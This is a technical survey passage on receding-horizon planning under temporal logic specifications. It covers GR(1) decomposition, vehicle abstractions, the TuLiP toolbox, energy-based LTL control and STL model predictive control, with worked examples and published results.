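Full synthesis costs on the order of $nm|V|^3$ by the cubic bound. The chain replaces it with $n(p+1)$ problems that have a single progress guarantee each. If the problem for $W^i_j$ involves the states in $V^i_j$, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=0}^{p} m\,|V^i_j|^3 .$$

Suppose ten sets of equal size divide the state space and each short problem covers two adjacent sets, a fifth of all states. Under a cubic bound, each problem takes $1/125$ as much computation as full synthesis for one guarantee, and all ten take 8 per cent. The total is 40 per cent under the quadratic bound of Bloem and colleagues, so the saving is modest given the effort of choosing the sets and finding $\Phi$.

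The large reductions in computation come from leaving out variables. On the road with 20 cells, a vehicle that plans four cells ahead can ignore obstacles further away, as long as $\Phi$ does not mention them. Its short problem has $4 \cdot 2^4 = 64$ states instead of 21 million. Solving 20 such problems takes about 5 million units of work by the cubic bound, compared with $9 \times 10^{21}$ for the full problem, and 82,000 compared with $4 \times 10^{14}$ by the quadratic bound. These are worst-case figures, and symbolic solvers often do much better, but the number of states now grows exponentially with the length of the horizon instead of the length of the road. This requires a task in which distant parts of the world don't affect the next few moves, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* accordingly presents the method as one for systems with a certain structure.

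Every $\Psi^i_j$ must be shown to be realizable before operation, but the strategies can be computed during operation, as the system needs them, and then have to cover only the state it has observed. *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* (Dathathri and Murray, 2017) describes earlier work of this kind as a feasibility check combined with online generation of short-horizon strategies. The paper itself identifies a class of GR(1) problems that can be split up and solved in parallel.

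### Why the method can miss a solution

The method is sound, since the controller is correct whenever the conditions of Theorem 1 hold, but incomplete, since the original specification may be realizable even when they fail. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* gives too short a horizon as one reason a short-horizon specification can be unrealizable.

The map can also be the problem. In the left-turn example, if we drop the assumption that the oncoming vehicle clears the junction and add a longer route around the block to cell 9, full synthesis finds the longer route. But if the map sends the car from cell 8 to cell 4, the specification for that step is unrealizable, because the oncoming vehicle can block cell 4 forever. The designer has to change the target, since $\Phi$ can only restrict the controller further.

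One division works whenever the original specification is realizable from all permitted initial states. Let $W^i_0$ contain all states that satisfy $J^s_i$, let $W^i_1$ contain all the others, and let $\Phi$ describe the states from which the controller can win the full game. The original winning strategy then solves every short problem. But finding this $\Phi$ requires solving the full game first, so this division saves no computation. Incompleteness thus results from the short horizon, and a longer horizon reduces it but makes the problems larger.

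Dropping variables has a similar drawback. Imagine a one-way fork with a gate further along each branch, beyond the horizon. Exactly one gate is open, and it stays open. A controller for the full problem has access to which gate is open and takes that branch. If the short problem at the fork leaves out the gates, $\Phi$ cannot refer to them either, so it must admit a branch regardless of which gate is open or exclude it altogether. If it admits a branch, a later problem is unsolvable whenever that branch's gate is closed. If it excludes both, the vehicle cannot leave the fork. Adding one bit to record which gate is open solves the problem, but doubles the number of states in every short problem that needs the bit.

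## Carrying out the abstract plan on a vehicle

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues plan on a finite abstraction of the vehicle and leave the driving to a separate controller. The guarantee carries over to the vehicle only if that controller can carry out every move in the abstraction.

### Dividing continuous states into cells

The abstraction divides the continuous states into cells, and within a cell each proposition of the specification must be true everywhere or false everywhere. If the specification mentions lanes, for example, no cell may straddle the line between two lanes. The solver then needs only the vehicle's current cell.

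The next step is to find out which moves between cells are possible. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems*, a conference paper of 2009, allow a move only if the vehicle can make it from every point of the starting cell, within a limited time and without entering a third cell. That paper assumed exact dynamics. The method's later version adds a bounded disturbance $d$, so that the vehicle moves according to

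$$s[t+1] = A\,s[t] + B\,u[t] + E\,d[t], \qquad u[t] \in \mathcal U,\;\; d[t] \in \mathcal D.$$

A move from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ is possible if, for every starting point $s[0]$ in $C$, there are a number of steps $N$ up to some limit and inputs $u[0], \dots, u[N-1]$ such that, for every sequence of disturbances,

$$s[t] \in C \;\text{ for } t < N, \qquad s[N] \in C'.$$

If the cells and the sets $\mathcal U$ and $\mathcal D$ have flat faces, each condition is a set of linear inequalities $h \cdot s[t] \le k$. The disturbances add a term to the left-hand side that depends on neither the starting point nor the inputs. Its largest value occurs at corners of $\mathcal D$, so a program can subtract this value from $k$ and then solve the problem as if there were no disturbances.

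Suppose wind can push a vehicle sideways by up to a tenth of a lane's width per step. By the third step of a plan, the wind may have moved the vehicle by 0.3 lane widths either way, so the planned position must be in the middle 0.4 of the lane. By the sixth step, the wind may have moved it by 0.6 lane widths, and no planned position guarantees that the vehicle stays in the lane. In practice, the controller measures the position at every step and solves the problem again for the remaining steps. The rest of the old plan is always a solution, as in the proof of recursive feasibility, and the controller doesn't have to append anything to it because the move ends at step $N$.

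### Why coarse cells make a feasible task look impossible

The requirement that a move must work from every point of a cell is strict, and large cells often fail it. In the vehicle model of the 2009 paper, position $z$ and speed $v$ along the road change every 0.1 time units according to

$$z' = z + 0.0952\,v + 0.0048\,q, \qquad v' = 0.9048\,v + 0.0952\,q,$$

where the thrust $q$ lies between about $-0.71$ and $0.71$ and the speed between $-1$ and $1$. Suppose there is one cell for each unit of road, containing all speeds. A vehicle at the rear edge of its cell may be rolling backwards at speed 1. Even with full forward thrust it rolls back another 0.092 units in the next step and leaves the cell on the wrong side. The test therefore rejects the move to the cell ahead, although most vehicles in the cell could make it. A vehicle at the front edge with speed 1 rules out the move to the cell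 behind in the same way, and neither vehicle can stay in its cell. The abstraction contains no moves along the road at all, and a solver would report that nobody can drive down it.

Splitting cells solves this problem. The algorithm of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues takes a pair of cells and computes the part of the first from which the vehicle can reach the second. It splits the first cell into this part and the remainder, then tests the new pairs. It stops when every further split would leave a piece smaller than a chosen volume. For the model above, after separating forward from reverse speeds, the algorithm divided each unit of road into 11 cells. The same division applies across the road, so a two-lane road has $11 \cdot 11 \cdot 2 = 242$ discrete vehicle states per unit of length.

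Synthesis requires more computation when the partition is finer, so the paper suggests starting with a coarse partition and refining it until the specification is realizable. No refinement will help if the vehicle cannot do the task at all, and the designer has no general way to tell whether that is the problem or the partition is still too coarse.

### Why the discrete guarantee holds on the road

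Suppose the solver has found a discrete run that satisfies the specification, and the controller carries out its moves in order. The vehicle spends some time steps in each cell before it enters the next, so the cells it occupies at successive time steps form the discrete run with repetitions. The propositions have the same values throughout a cell, and an LTL formula without the operator "next" has the same truth value on two runs that differ only in repetitions. The continuous run therefore satisfies the specification too.

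The specification must avoid the "next" operator because it has different meanings in the abstract run and the vehicle's continuous run. "In the left lane at the next step" refers to the next cell in the abstract run, but to the moment 0.1 time units later in the continuous run. The rules for possible moves between cells do use "next", but they are part of the solver's model and place no extra requirement on the continuous run.

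The argument covers only the sampled time steps, so a vehicle could cut across the corner of an occupied cell between two samples without violating anything in the model. Because each discrete state includes the obstacles, the argument also requires that they change no more often than the vehicle makes abstract moves.

### Three layers with different tasks

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues organise the controller in three layers, each of which works on a longer time scale than the one below it.

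| Layer | Receives | Computes | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal generator | the current progress guarantee and the set $W^i_j$ the vehicle is in | a route through the sets to $W^i_0$ | the next short-horizon problem |
| Trajectory planner | that problem and the observed state of vehicle and obstacles | a strategy that reaches the target set | the next cell to enter |
| Continuous controller | the next cell and the measured position and speed | inputs that make the move despite disturbances | commands to the vehicle |

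The goal generator treats the sets as nodes of a graph and searches for a path, so it needs no model of obstacles or vehicle dynamics. The trajectory planner handles the obstacles but represents the dynamics only as a list of possible moves. Only the continuous controller uses the equations of motion, and it never has to plan beyond the neighbouring cell.

Information also has to flow upwards. If the environment breaks an assumption, the trajectory planner's strategy loses its guarantee, and the goal generator has to find a route that avoids the affected part of the graph.

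### From a straight road to a road network

In the 2009 paper, the vehicle drives along a two-lane road 30 units long on which obstacles appear without warning. It must stay in the right lane unless an obstacle blocks it. Every unit of each lane may contain an obstacle, so the full problem has up to $242 \cdot 30 \cdot 2^{60}$ states, about $8 \times 10^{21}$. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues therefore planned only two units ahead. The invariant $\Phi$ had to exclude cells with no outgoing moves and states whose only remaining moves led into an obstacle or an illegal lane change. The synthesis took 1,230 seconds and produced an automaton with 2,845 nodes. During synthesis, the computer generated 96,796 nodes, just under the roughly 97,500 at which it usually crashed. Without the short horizon, it could not have handled a road longer than three units.

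The simulated vehicle reached the end of the road, but it drove as close as it could to the line between the lanes, because its limited thrust would otherwise have kept it from changing lanes in time to avoid a sudden obstacle. The specification required it to stay in the right lane, but not in the centre of that lane. Keeping it in the centre would take another formula and smaller cells.

The main experiment in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* is a simulated network of roads divided into 282 cells. The vehicle must visit two of the cells again and again, forever. It has to avoid obstacles and follow rules for lanes and intersections, and it can detect obstacles only up to two cells ahead. With $M$ cells, the obstacles can form $2^M$ patterns and the vehicle has $2M$ states, which gives

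$$2M \cdot 2^M$$

states in total. For $M = 282$ this is about $10^{87}$. A short problem involves only nine cells, so it has $18 \cdot 512 = 9{,}216$ states. The resulting automata had fewer than 900 states each, and computing one took about 1.5 seconds. When Wongpiromsarn and colleagues tried to synthesise a controller for the whole network at once, the computer ran out of memory.

The short problems took much less time than on the straight road, partly because the network model has only two vehicle states per cell, whereas the straight-road model has 121 for each unit of each lane. The 1.5-second result therefore shows how much time dividing the problem saves when the vehicle can move easily between neighbouring cells. A vehicle with more momentum needs more discrete states, so each short problem takes longer.

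In one run of the network simulation, obstacles blocked a road completely, which the environment assumptions had ruled out, so the strategy for that stretch no longer had a guarantee. The goal generator removed the blocked connection from its graph and found another route, and the vehicle continued to visit both cells. This recovery works only if the network has another route and the vehicle is still in a state from which a short-horizon problem on that route can be solved.

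The cell-to-cell test has to include disturbances. In another simulation, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues left them out of the planning model, and the vehicle strayed out of its lane. The discrete plan was correct, but the continuous controller planned paths without the margins the disturbances required.

### Leaving out obstacles without losing the guarantee

To get from 282 cells to nine, the designers had to decide which obstacles a short problem could ignore. Fält, Raman and Murray (2015), in *Variable Elimination for Scalable Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning*, point out that the designers did this by hand, including only the parts of the specification that seemed relevant. Deleting an obstacle from a problem means assuming that it is never there. If the vehicle can reach the obstacle's cell, the proof no longer applies.

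Their method replaces this judgement with a check. For each short problem, the designer chooses the sets that the vehicle may pass through on its way to the target. The program then looks for environment variables that don't occur in any guarantee on these sets, including $\Phi$ and the target. It removes such a variable $e$ from a formula $f$ by allowing both of its values:

$$\exists e\, f \;=\; f|_{e=0} \,\vee\, f|_{e=1}.$$

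The guarantees stay the same, since they do not depend on $e$, while the assumptions become weaker or stay the same. For example, if the assumption is that obstacles never occupy cells 5 and 6 at the same time, removing the variable for cell 6 reduces it to "true", which assumes nothing. A controller for the reduced problem works under assumptions no stronger than the original ones, so it also solves the original problem. The reduced problem may have no solution even when the original does, because solving it may require the lost assumption.

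Fält and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a bend. Without short horizons, controllers for roads of length 3, 4 and 5 had 163, 698 and 2,827 states, and the solver crashed at length 6. The table below gives the results with variable elimination for a road with ten segments before the bend and ten after it.

| Horizon | Time to remove variables | Time to synthesise all controllers | Largest controller | All controllers together |
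|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 segment | 568 s | 22 s | 231 states | 1,012 states |
| 2 segments | 571 s | 105 s | 303 states | 4,440 states |

Removing the variables took far longer than the synthesis it made possible, but it also showed that most of the problems were the same. With a horizon of one segment, a typical problem kept only four obstacle variables, one for each of the two lanes in the vehicle's segment and the next. The program compared the reduced problems and sorted them into five classes: one for the start of the road, one for its end, two for the bend, and one for all the others. Each class needs only one controller, whose variables are renamed for each segment.

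### Choosing between targets during operation

The original map gives every set a single next target. If a door on the way may be shut, the set has to be large enough to contain a detour. Raman, Fält and colleagues (2015), in *Online Horizon Selection in Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning*, allow each set several targets. A strategy has to reach one of them, and which one depends on what the environment does.

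The invariant also changes, from one $\Phi$ for the whole task to a separate $\Phi^i$ for each progress guarantee. Each $\Phi^i$ only has to hold while the controller pursues guarantee $i$. For this to be safe, every state that completes guarantee $i$ with $\Phi^i$ true must also satisfy the invariant of the next guarantee. The controller may then enter a state from which it can reach the current goal but not another, as long as it leaves that state before turning to the other goal.

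The designer now supplies only the sets and no longer has to provide the map. For each set, a program tests which combinations of targets make its short problem realizable. It can skip any combination that contains a smaller one already known to work, since adding targets only makes the problem easier. Finding the invariants remains the harder part. Raman and colleagues use the counterexample method of the original paper, which may fail to find an invariant that exists, and they describe a complete method as an open question.

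Their example is a search-and-rescue robot in a building with 16 rooms in a four-by-four grid. A person in need of rescue may appear in any room, one at a time, and the robot has to get there while a timer $T$ is still below 6. One door between adjacent rooms may be blocked, and it stays blocked as long as the person is waiting. Suppose the person is in the corner room $(1,1)$. From the neighbouring room $(2,1)$ the robot needs one step if the door between them is open and three if it is blocked, so the invariant for that room is

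$$(T < 5 \,\wedge\, \text{door open}) \;\vee\; (T < 3).$$

From $(2,2)$ there are two routes of two steps each, and a single blocked door cannot close both, so $T < 4$ is enough.

For the room $(3,1)$, the paper requires that $T < 2$, or that $T < 4$ and the door to $(2,1)$ is open. This condition is too weak. If the blocked door is the one between $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, a robot in $(3,1)$ needs four steps, so at $T = 3$ it would arrive too late. The second alternative must also require the door between $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to be open. A realizability test of the short problem would return this case as a counterexample, so the test is worth running even when someone has worked out the invariant by hand.

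With several targets per set, each short problem in this example covers at most four rooms. With a single target per set, all rooms at a similar distance from the goal must be in one set so that the robot can choose between routes, and the largest short problem covers the seven rooms along the two far walls. The reduction from seven rooms to four is modest, but the number of rooms at a given distance grows with the grid. Raman and colleagues report no running times.

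Having several targets also makes the controller less dependent on the goal generator. When an assumption fails in one set, the controller removes that set from the graph and checks whether every remaining set still has a target. If so, it can keep using its existing strategies, whereas the original design needs a new route from the goal generator. Like the driving studies, this one does not use a physical robot.

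### The TuLiP toolbox

Much of this work uses TuLiP, the Temporal Logic Planning toolbox. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and colleagues introduced it in *TuLiP* (2011) as a Python program that combines finite abstraction, synthesis from LTL specifications and receding-horizon planning. Fält and colleagues implemented their variable elimination in it. *Control design for hybrid systems with TuLiP* is a later tutorial that describes its use for systems with both discrete and continuous states, including those with disturbances.

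The TuLiP toolbox has changed a great deal since the driving experiments. According to its *Introduction*, version 1.0 reorganised the program so thoroughly that code for earlier versions has to be rewritten from scratch. According to piwheels' *tulip*, version 1.3.0 came out in November 2016 and version 1.4.0, the latest listed, in March 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tulip* records that version 1.4.0 removed the connection to JTLV, the solver used for the 282-cell network. Repeating that experiment with the current release therefore requires a different solver, and the running times would not be directly comparable.

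Version 1.4.0 also added a new algorithm for computing abstractions and a module for minimum-violation planning, which searches for the plan that violates the rules least when no plan can satisfy them all. The user's guide for this version, TuLiP (2024), has chapters on specifications, grid worlds and linear systems with disturbances, and its benchmarks cover robot motion planning and aircraft electric power systems. It has no chapter on receding-horizon planning, the feature in the original paper's title.

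## Optimising over the horizon under temporal constraints

The planner of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues follows one strategy until the vehicle reaches a lower-ranked set, and it cannot pursue rewards that appear along the way. Ordinary receding-horizon control can pursue them because it replans at every step, but it may then never finish its task. Constraints on each plan can prevent this by forcing the robot's distance to its goal to shrink on a finite graph, or by enforcing deadlines for continuous signals.

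### Energy as a distance to the goal

*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) considers a robot that moves on a finite graph. Each state has labels, such as "base" or "unsafe", and a reward that changes over time. The robot sees only the rewards near it. It must satisfy an LTL formula over its infinite run while collecting as much reward as it can. The formula need not be in GR(1) form, but there is no game against an environment because the robot alone chooses the next state.

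A program first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading the run. The program then builds a product whose states are pairs $(q, s)$ of a graph state $q$ and an automaton state $s$. The pair $(q,s)$ leads to $(q',s')$ if the graph has an edge from $q$ to $q'$ and the automaton can move from $s$ to $s'$ on reading the labels of $q$. A path through the product that visits pairs with an accepting $s$ infinitely often corresponds to a run that satisfies the formula.

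Some accepting pairs are useless because the robot can never reach another one afterwards. Let $F^\star$ be the largest set of accepting pairs from each of which the robot can return to the set. The energy of a pair $p$ is the length of the shortest path to this set,

$$V(p) = \min_{p' \in F^\star} \mathrm{dist}(p, p'),$$

or infinity if no path exists. The robot can still satisfy the formula from $p$ exactly if $V(p)$ is finite. If $V(p)$ is finite and positive, the next pair on a shortest path has lower energy.

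### Three constraints that force progress

At step $k$ the planner chooses a path $p_{1|k}, \dots, p_{N|k}$ with the highest total reward, based on the rewards currently visible. It then makes the first move and plans again. The constraint on the new path depends on the previous plan.

| Situation at step $k$ | Constraint on the new plan | A plan that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| $V(p_k) > 0$, and the old plan never reaches energy 0 | $V(p_{N\mid k}) < V(p_{N\mid k-1})$ | the rest of the old plan, then one move along a shortest path |
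| $V(p_k) > 0$, and the old plan first reaches energy 0 at position $i$ | $V(p_{i-1\mid k}) = 0$ | the rest of the old plan, then any move |
| $V(p_k) = 0$ | $V(p_{N\mid k}) < \infty$ | any path on the way back to $F^\star$, continued beyond it if necessary |

The last column shows that a valid plan always exists, by the same shifting argument that proves recursive feasibility in general. Progress follows from the other two columns. As long as no plan reaches energy 0, the energy at the end of the plan falls at every step. This energy can take only finitely many values, so some plan eventually reaches 0. From then on, the state with energy 0 appears at least one position earlier in each new plan, until the robot reaches energy 0. The planner then starts over, so the robot visits $F^\star$ infinitely often and satisfies the formula. The energy of the robot's current state may rise temporarily,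 which lets the robot collect rewards along the way.

One example is a robot that has to return to its base infinitely often, $G F\,\textit{base}$. It can move both ways between the base and a corridor and between the corridor and a garden. From the garden it can also drop into a cellar, which it cannot leave. Tracking the formula requires no memory, so the four places can serve as the product states. The base, corridor, garden and cellar have energies of 0, 1, 2 and infinity, and rewards of 1, 1, 5 and 20 per visit. The horizon is two moves.

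| Step | Robot at | Constraint | Chosen plan | Best plan by reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | base | finite energy at the end | corridor, garden | corridor, garden |
| 1 | corridor | energy below 2 at the end | garden, corridor | garden, cellar |
| 2 | garden | energy below 1 at the end | corridor, base | cellar, cellar |
| 3 | corridor | energy 0 after one move | base, corridor | garden, cellar |

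At step 4 the robot is back at the base and the cycle repeats. A planner that maximised reward alone would drop into the cellar on its third move. Closing the cellar would not help, because the planner would then move back and forth between the corridor and the garden forever, earning a reward of 6 every two moves.

For the first step, Ding and colleagues require finite energy only at the starting state, which is not enough. A robot that starts in the garden meets this requirement, but its best plan leads into the cellar, where no plan meets the constraints. Their proof relies on the assumption that every move from a state with finite energy leads to another such state, which is false in the garden. Also requiring finite energy at the end of the first plan, as in the table, repairs the proof.

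In the case study, the robot moves on a grid of 100 points and has to visit a base, a survey point and a charger in turn while avoiding unsafe points. The automaton has 12 states, so the product has 1,200. Computing the product and the energies took 4 seconds, and each planning step with a horizon of four took 1 to 3 seconds. The robot first completed the task after 55 steps. It collected more reward than an earlier controller that carried out each plan to its end before making a new one. The number of paths to search grows exponentially with the horizon, although dynamic programming is expected to reduce this.

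Requiring steady progress can also be a drawback. *Attraction-Based Receding Horizon Path Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Tůmová and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a garbage truck that must visit two disposal plants in turn. If every plan has to bring the truck closer to the next plant, it may arrive half empty. The paper's method lets the user define a preference function that weighs progress against reward. For example, the function can stay low for 100 time units after the last visit and then rise steeply. The truck can postpone its visit while the function is low, but only for a finite time.

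### Deadlines and margins

The energy method needs a finite graph, and "again and again" does not limit the time between visits. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes continuous quantities directly, using inequalities such as $T > 20$ as propositions, and its operators have time bounds. For example, $F_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$ means that the temperature exceeds 20 degrees at some time within the next two hours. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) extends a 2014 method that plans with such formulas without first building an abstraction or a Büchi automaton.

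Every STL formula $\varphi$ has a robustness value $\rho^\varphi$, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates it. For an inequality $\mu(x) > 0$, the value at time $t$ is $\mu(x_t)$. The other operators follow from it:

$$\rho^{\neg\varphi} = -\rho^{\varphi}, \qquad \rho^{\varphi \wedge \psi} = \min(\rho^\varphi, \rho^\psi), \qquad \rho^{\varphi \vee \psi} = \max(\rho^\varphi, \rho^\psi),$$

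$$\rho^{G_{[a,b]}\varphi}(t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho^\varphi(t'), \qquad \rho^{F_{[a,b]}\varphi}(t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho^\varphi(t').$$

To compute the robustness of "until", take the smaller of the second formula's margin at $t'$ and the first formula's worst margin up to $t'$, then maximise over all permitted times $t'$. The signal satisfies a formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if negative. If hourly readings are 18, 19.5 and 21 degrees, the margins for $T > 20$ are $-2$, $-0.5$ and $1$. The robustness of $F_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$ is the largest margin, 1, and that of $G_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$ is the smallest, $-2$.

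### Encoding a formula for a solver

Raman and colleagues turn the formula into constraints of a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a room at 18 degrees that loses half a degree per hour, while its heater adds between 0 and 2 degrees:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t - 0.5 + u_t, \qquad 0 \le u_t \le 2.$$

To encode $F_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$, a variable $z_t$ that is 0 or 1 records for each of the three readings whether $T_t$ exceeds 20. With a large number $M$, say 100, and a small one $\varepsilon$, say 0.01, the constraints are

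$$T_t - 20 \le M z_t - \varepsilon, \qquad 20 - T_t \le M(1 - z_t) - \varepsilon, \qquad z_0 + z_1 + z_2 \ge 1.$$

If $z_t = 1$, the second inequality forces $T_t$ to be at least 20.01, while the first imposes no real limit. If $z_t = 0$, the first inequality limits $T_t$ and the second imposes no real limit. The last inequality expresses "eventually". The room starts at 18 degrees and cannot exceed 19.5 after one hour, so only $z_2$ can be 1. Making $z_2 = 1$ requires at least 3.01 degrees of total heating.

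For $G_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$, all three variables would have to be 1, so the solver would have nothing to choose. Raman and colleagues prove that formulas built only from linear inequalities, "and" and "always" keep a convex problem convex. With linear dynamics and a linear cost, a solver can then find a plan in polynomial time. "Or" and "eventually" make the problem harder because the solver has to decide which alternative to satisfy and when.

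A second encoding computes the robustness value itself, with extra binary variables that select the smallest or largest margin. The planner can then maximise the margin instead of only keeping it positive, but the solving time is hard to predict. In a test with a horizon of 30 steps, one formula required a signal to exceed a threshold within 0.2 seconds and two other signals to do so within the next 0.1 seconds. The solver took 0.22 seconds with the simple encoding and 238.6 seconds with the robust one. Another formula with almost as many constraints in the robust encoding took 0.14 seconds.

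### What the planner must remember

Suppose the room must be warm at least once in every three consecutive readings, $G F_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$. A planner that starts afresh at every step may never warm the room if it heats as little and as late as possible. At 18 degrees, it heats by 1.01 and plans to heat by 2 in the following hour. An hour later the room is at 18.51 degrees, and the new plan is to heat by 0.5 and then by 2. The 0.5 only balances the heat loss, so the room stays at 18.51 degrees and the planner makes the same plan every hour. The room never gets above 20 degrees, even though every plan satisfies $F_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$.

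The planner must therefore track which deadlines are still open. Let $\psi$ be the formula inside "always" and $H$ its bound, the maximum number of steps ahead needed to evaluate it. Raman and colleagues plan over a window of $2H$ steps, half in the past and half in the future. They keep the last $H$ inputs fixed and require $\psi$ to hold from every starting time between $t-H$ and the current step $t$. In the heater example, $H = 2$. After readings of 18 and 18.51 degrees, only the next reading can still meet the first reading's deadline, so the heater must run at full power, and the room reaches 20.01 degrees.

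Their theorem states that the whole run satisfies $G\psi$ if every planning problem has a solution. This is because by time $t+H$ the planner has fixed all the inputs that decide whether $\psi$ holds from time $t$, and the problem it solves at $t+H$ requires $\psi$ to hold on those inputs.

The theorem does not guarantee that the solutions exist. Suppose the room is at 20.01 degrees and a weaker heater can add at most 0.7 degrees per hour. The current reading meets every open deadline, so the optimal plan is to switch the heater off. An hour later the room is at 19.51 degrees and a new deadline has begun. Full heating for two hours brings the room only to 19.91 degrees, so no plan can meet it. The horizon $H$ comes from the formula alone, but how far ahead the planner needs to look also depends on the heater. A terminal constraint requiring every plan to end at 20.01 degrees or more would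 prevent this failure, because the heater can hold that temperature by adding 0.5 degrees per hour.

*Collaborative design of fault diagnosis and fault tolerance control* (2025) includes a proof of recursive feasibility for nested STL formulas. It uses sets in which the state must lie at regular intervals, and concludes that if the first problem is solvable, the controlled system meets its constraints from then on. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) encodes the formula in a function $h(x,t)$ that must stay at or above 0. For a heating deadline, $h$ could be the room's lead over a minimum temperature that rises until the deadline. Each input must satisfy

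$$h(x_{t+1}, t+1) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t, t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

so $h$ never becomes negative if it starts at or above 0. The proof assumes that such an input is available at every step, which the weak heater again shows is not automatic.

The theorem of Raman and colleagues also assumes an exact forecast of all disturbances over the planning window. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) drops this assumption for linear systems with bounded disturbances, but its method is conservative and may reject feasible tasks.

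Remembering the past causes a different problem when the planner maximises robustness. The robustness of an "always" formula is the worst margin so far, so after one small margin, no later action can raise the score, and any later margins above it score the same. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) scores only the rest of the run against what remains of the formula. For example, after one cold reading, $F_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$ becomes $F_{[0,1]}(T > 20)$. In the paper's simulations, this score led to better performance than traditional robustness.

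### Solve times

Raman and colleagues tested their method on a thermal model of a building, fitted to historical data. The temperature had to stay above a comfort level whenever the room was occupied, with as little heating as possible. The horizon was 24 steps of half an hour. Constructing the optimisation problem took 4.1 seconds and solving it took 0.15 seconds. Construction can happen once in advance, so the method is fast enough for a building. The task was also easy, because occupancy was known and the "always" operator leaves the solver few choices.

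Exact solvers still struggle with harder tasks. In the benchmarks of *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a mixed-integer program finds the optimal plan but runs out of time as the scenarios grow. The paper's own method, which alternates between simpler subproblems, is faster than a baseline that searches a graph of convex regions and comes close to the best margins, but in one benchmark it produced a needlessly looping route. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the guarantee of finding a plan if one exists. They replace the mixed-integer linear program with constraints for an SMT solver, which decides logical formulas over numbers, and report that it performs best on tasks with long horizons. *Domain-Aware Machine Learning for Accelerating MILP-Based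 Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2025) keeps the mixed-integer encoding and uses machine learning to speed up planning.

A linear encoding also needs linear dynamics. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses a Koopman model, which describes nonlinear dynamics as linear ones in a larger set of variables, to apply STL to an AC-DC power converter. Engineers often fit such models to data, and a plan that satisfies the formula in the model may violate it on the real system if the model's error exceeds the plan's margin.

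### When part of the task is impossible

A planner with no valid plan should not simply stop. Cai, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications*, split the formula into a hard part, such as avoiding obstacles, and a soft part that the robot should satisfy as far as it can. They extend the energy method with a relaxed product, in which the automaton may move as if the robot had seen different labels. Such a move costs

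$$\text{distance} + \beta \cdot (\text{number of labels that would have to change}),$$

and it costs infinity if it violates the hard part. If the survey point has disappeared, for example, the automaton can proceed as if the robot had visited it, at a cost of $\beta$, and the robot goes on to its next station. The energy is now the cheapest cost of reaching $F^\star$. When the robot discovers an obstacle, only the costs change and $F^\star$ stays the same, so the program does not have to compute it again.

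The planner multiplies each plan's reward by $e^{-\kappa v}$, where $v$ is the soft cost of the plan's first move. With the published settings, $\beta = 500$ and $\kappa = 100$, a single wrong label multiplies the reward by $e^{-50{,}000}$. The robot therefore violates the soft part only if every plan that meets the energy constraint begins with a violation.

The objective applies the infinite cost of violating the hard part only to the first move of a plan, so a later move may lead through an obstacle. By the time that move is due, the energy constraints may allow no alternative. Cai and colleagues assume that the hard part always remains feasible. Applying the infinite cost to every move would guarantee this as long as the obstacles stay where they are, because the rest of a safe plan is also safe.

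In the simulation, the robot toured four stations for 200 steps, and the survey points disappeared after step 100. The energy then jumped whenever the robot had to violate the task and fell afterwards. The time per planning step was also measured on larger grids.

| Grid | Product states | Horizon | Mean time per step | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2,800 | 4 | 1.70 s | 2.91 s |
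| 10 × 10 | 2,800 | 6 | 1.81 s | 3.6 s |
| 30 × 30 | 25,200 | 4 | 3.12 s | 5.45 s |
| 30 × 30 | 25,200 | 8 | 4.83 s | 9.12 s |
| 50 × 50 | 70,000 | 4 | 6.11 s | 14.9 s |

The paper reports 700,000 states for the largest grid, but 2,500 grid cells times 28 automaton states is 70,000. The mean time grew far more slowly than the number of states because the program updates only what new sensor readings have changed. Even on the smallest grid, the program is too slow for a robot that has to decide every second.

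In STL, a planner can relax either the margin or the deadline. With the weak heater, a room at 18 degrees can reach only 18.4 degrees within two hours, so $F_{[0,2]}(T > 20)$ is impossible. Raman and colleagues suggest accepting any robustness above $-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ must exceed 1.6 degrees in this case. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) extends the time bounds instead, and the room would exceed 20 degrees after 11 hours. The problem remains a MILP if the dynamics and inequalities are linear.

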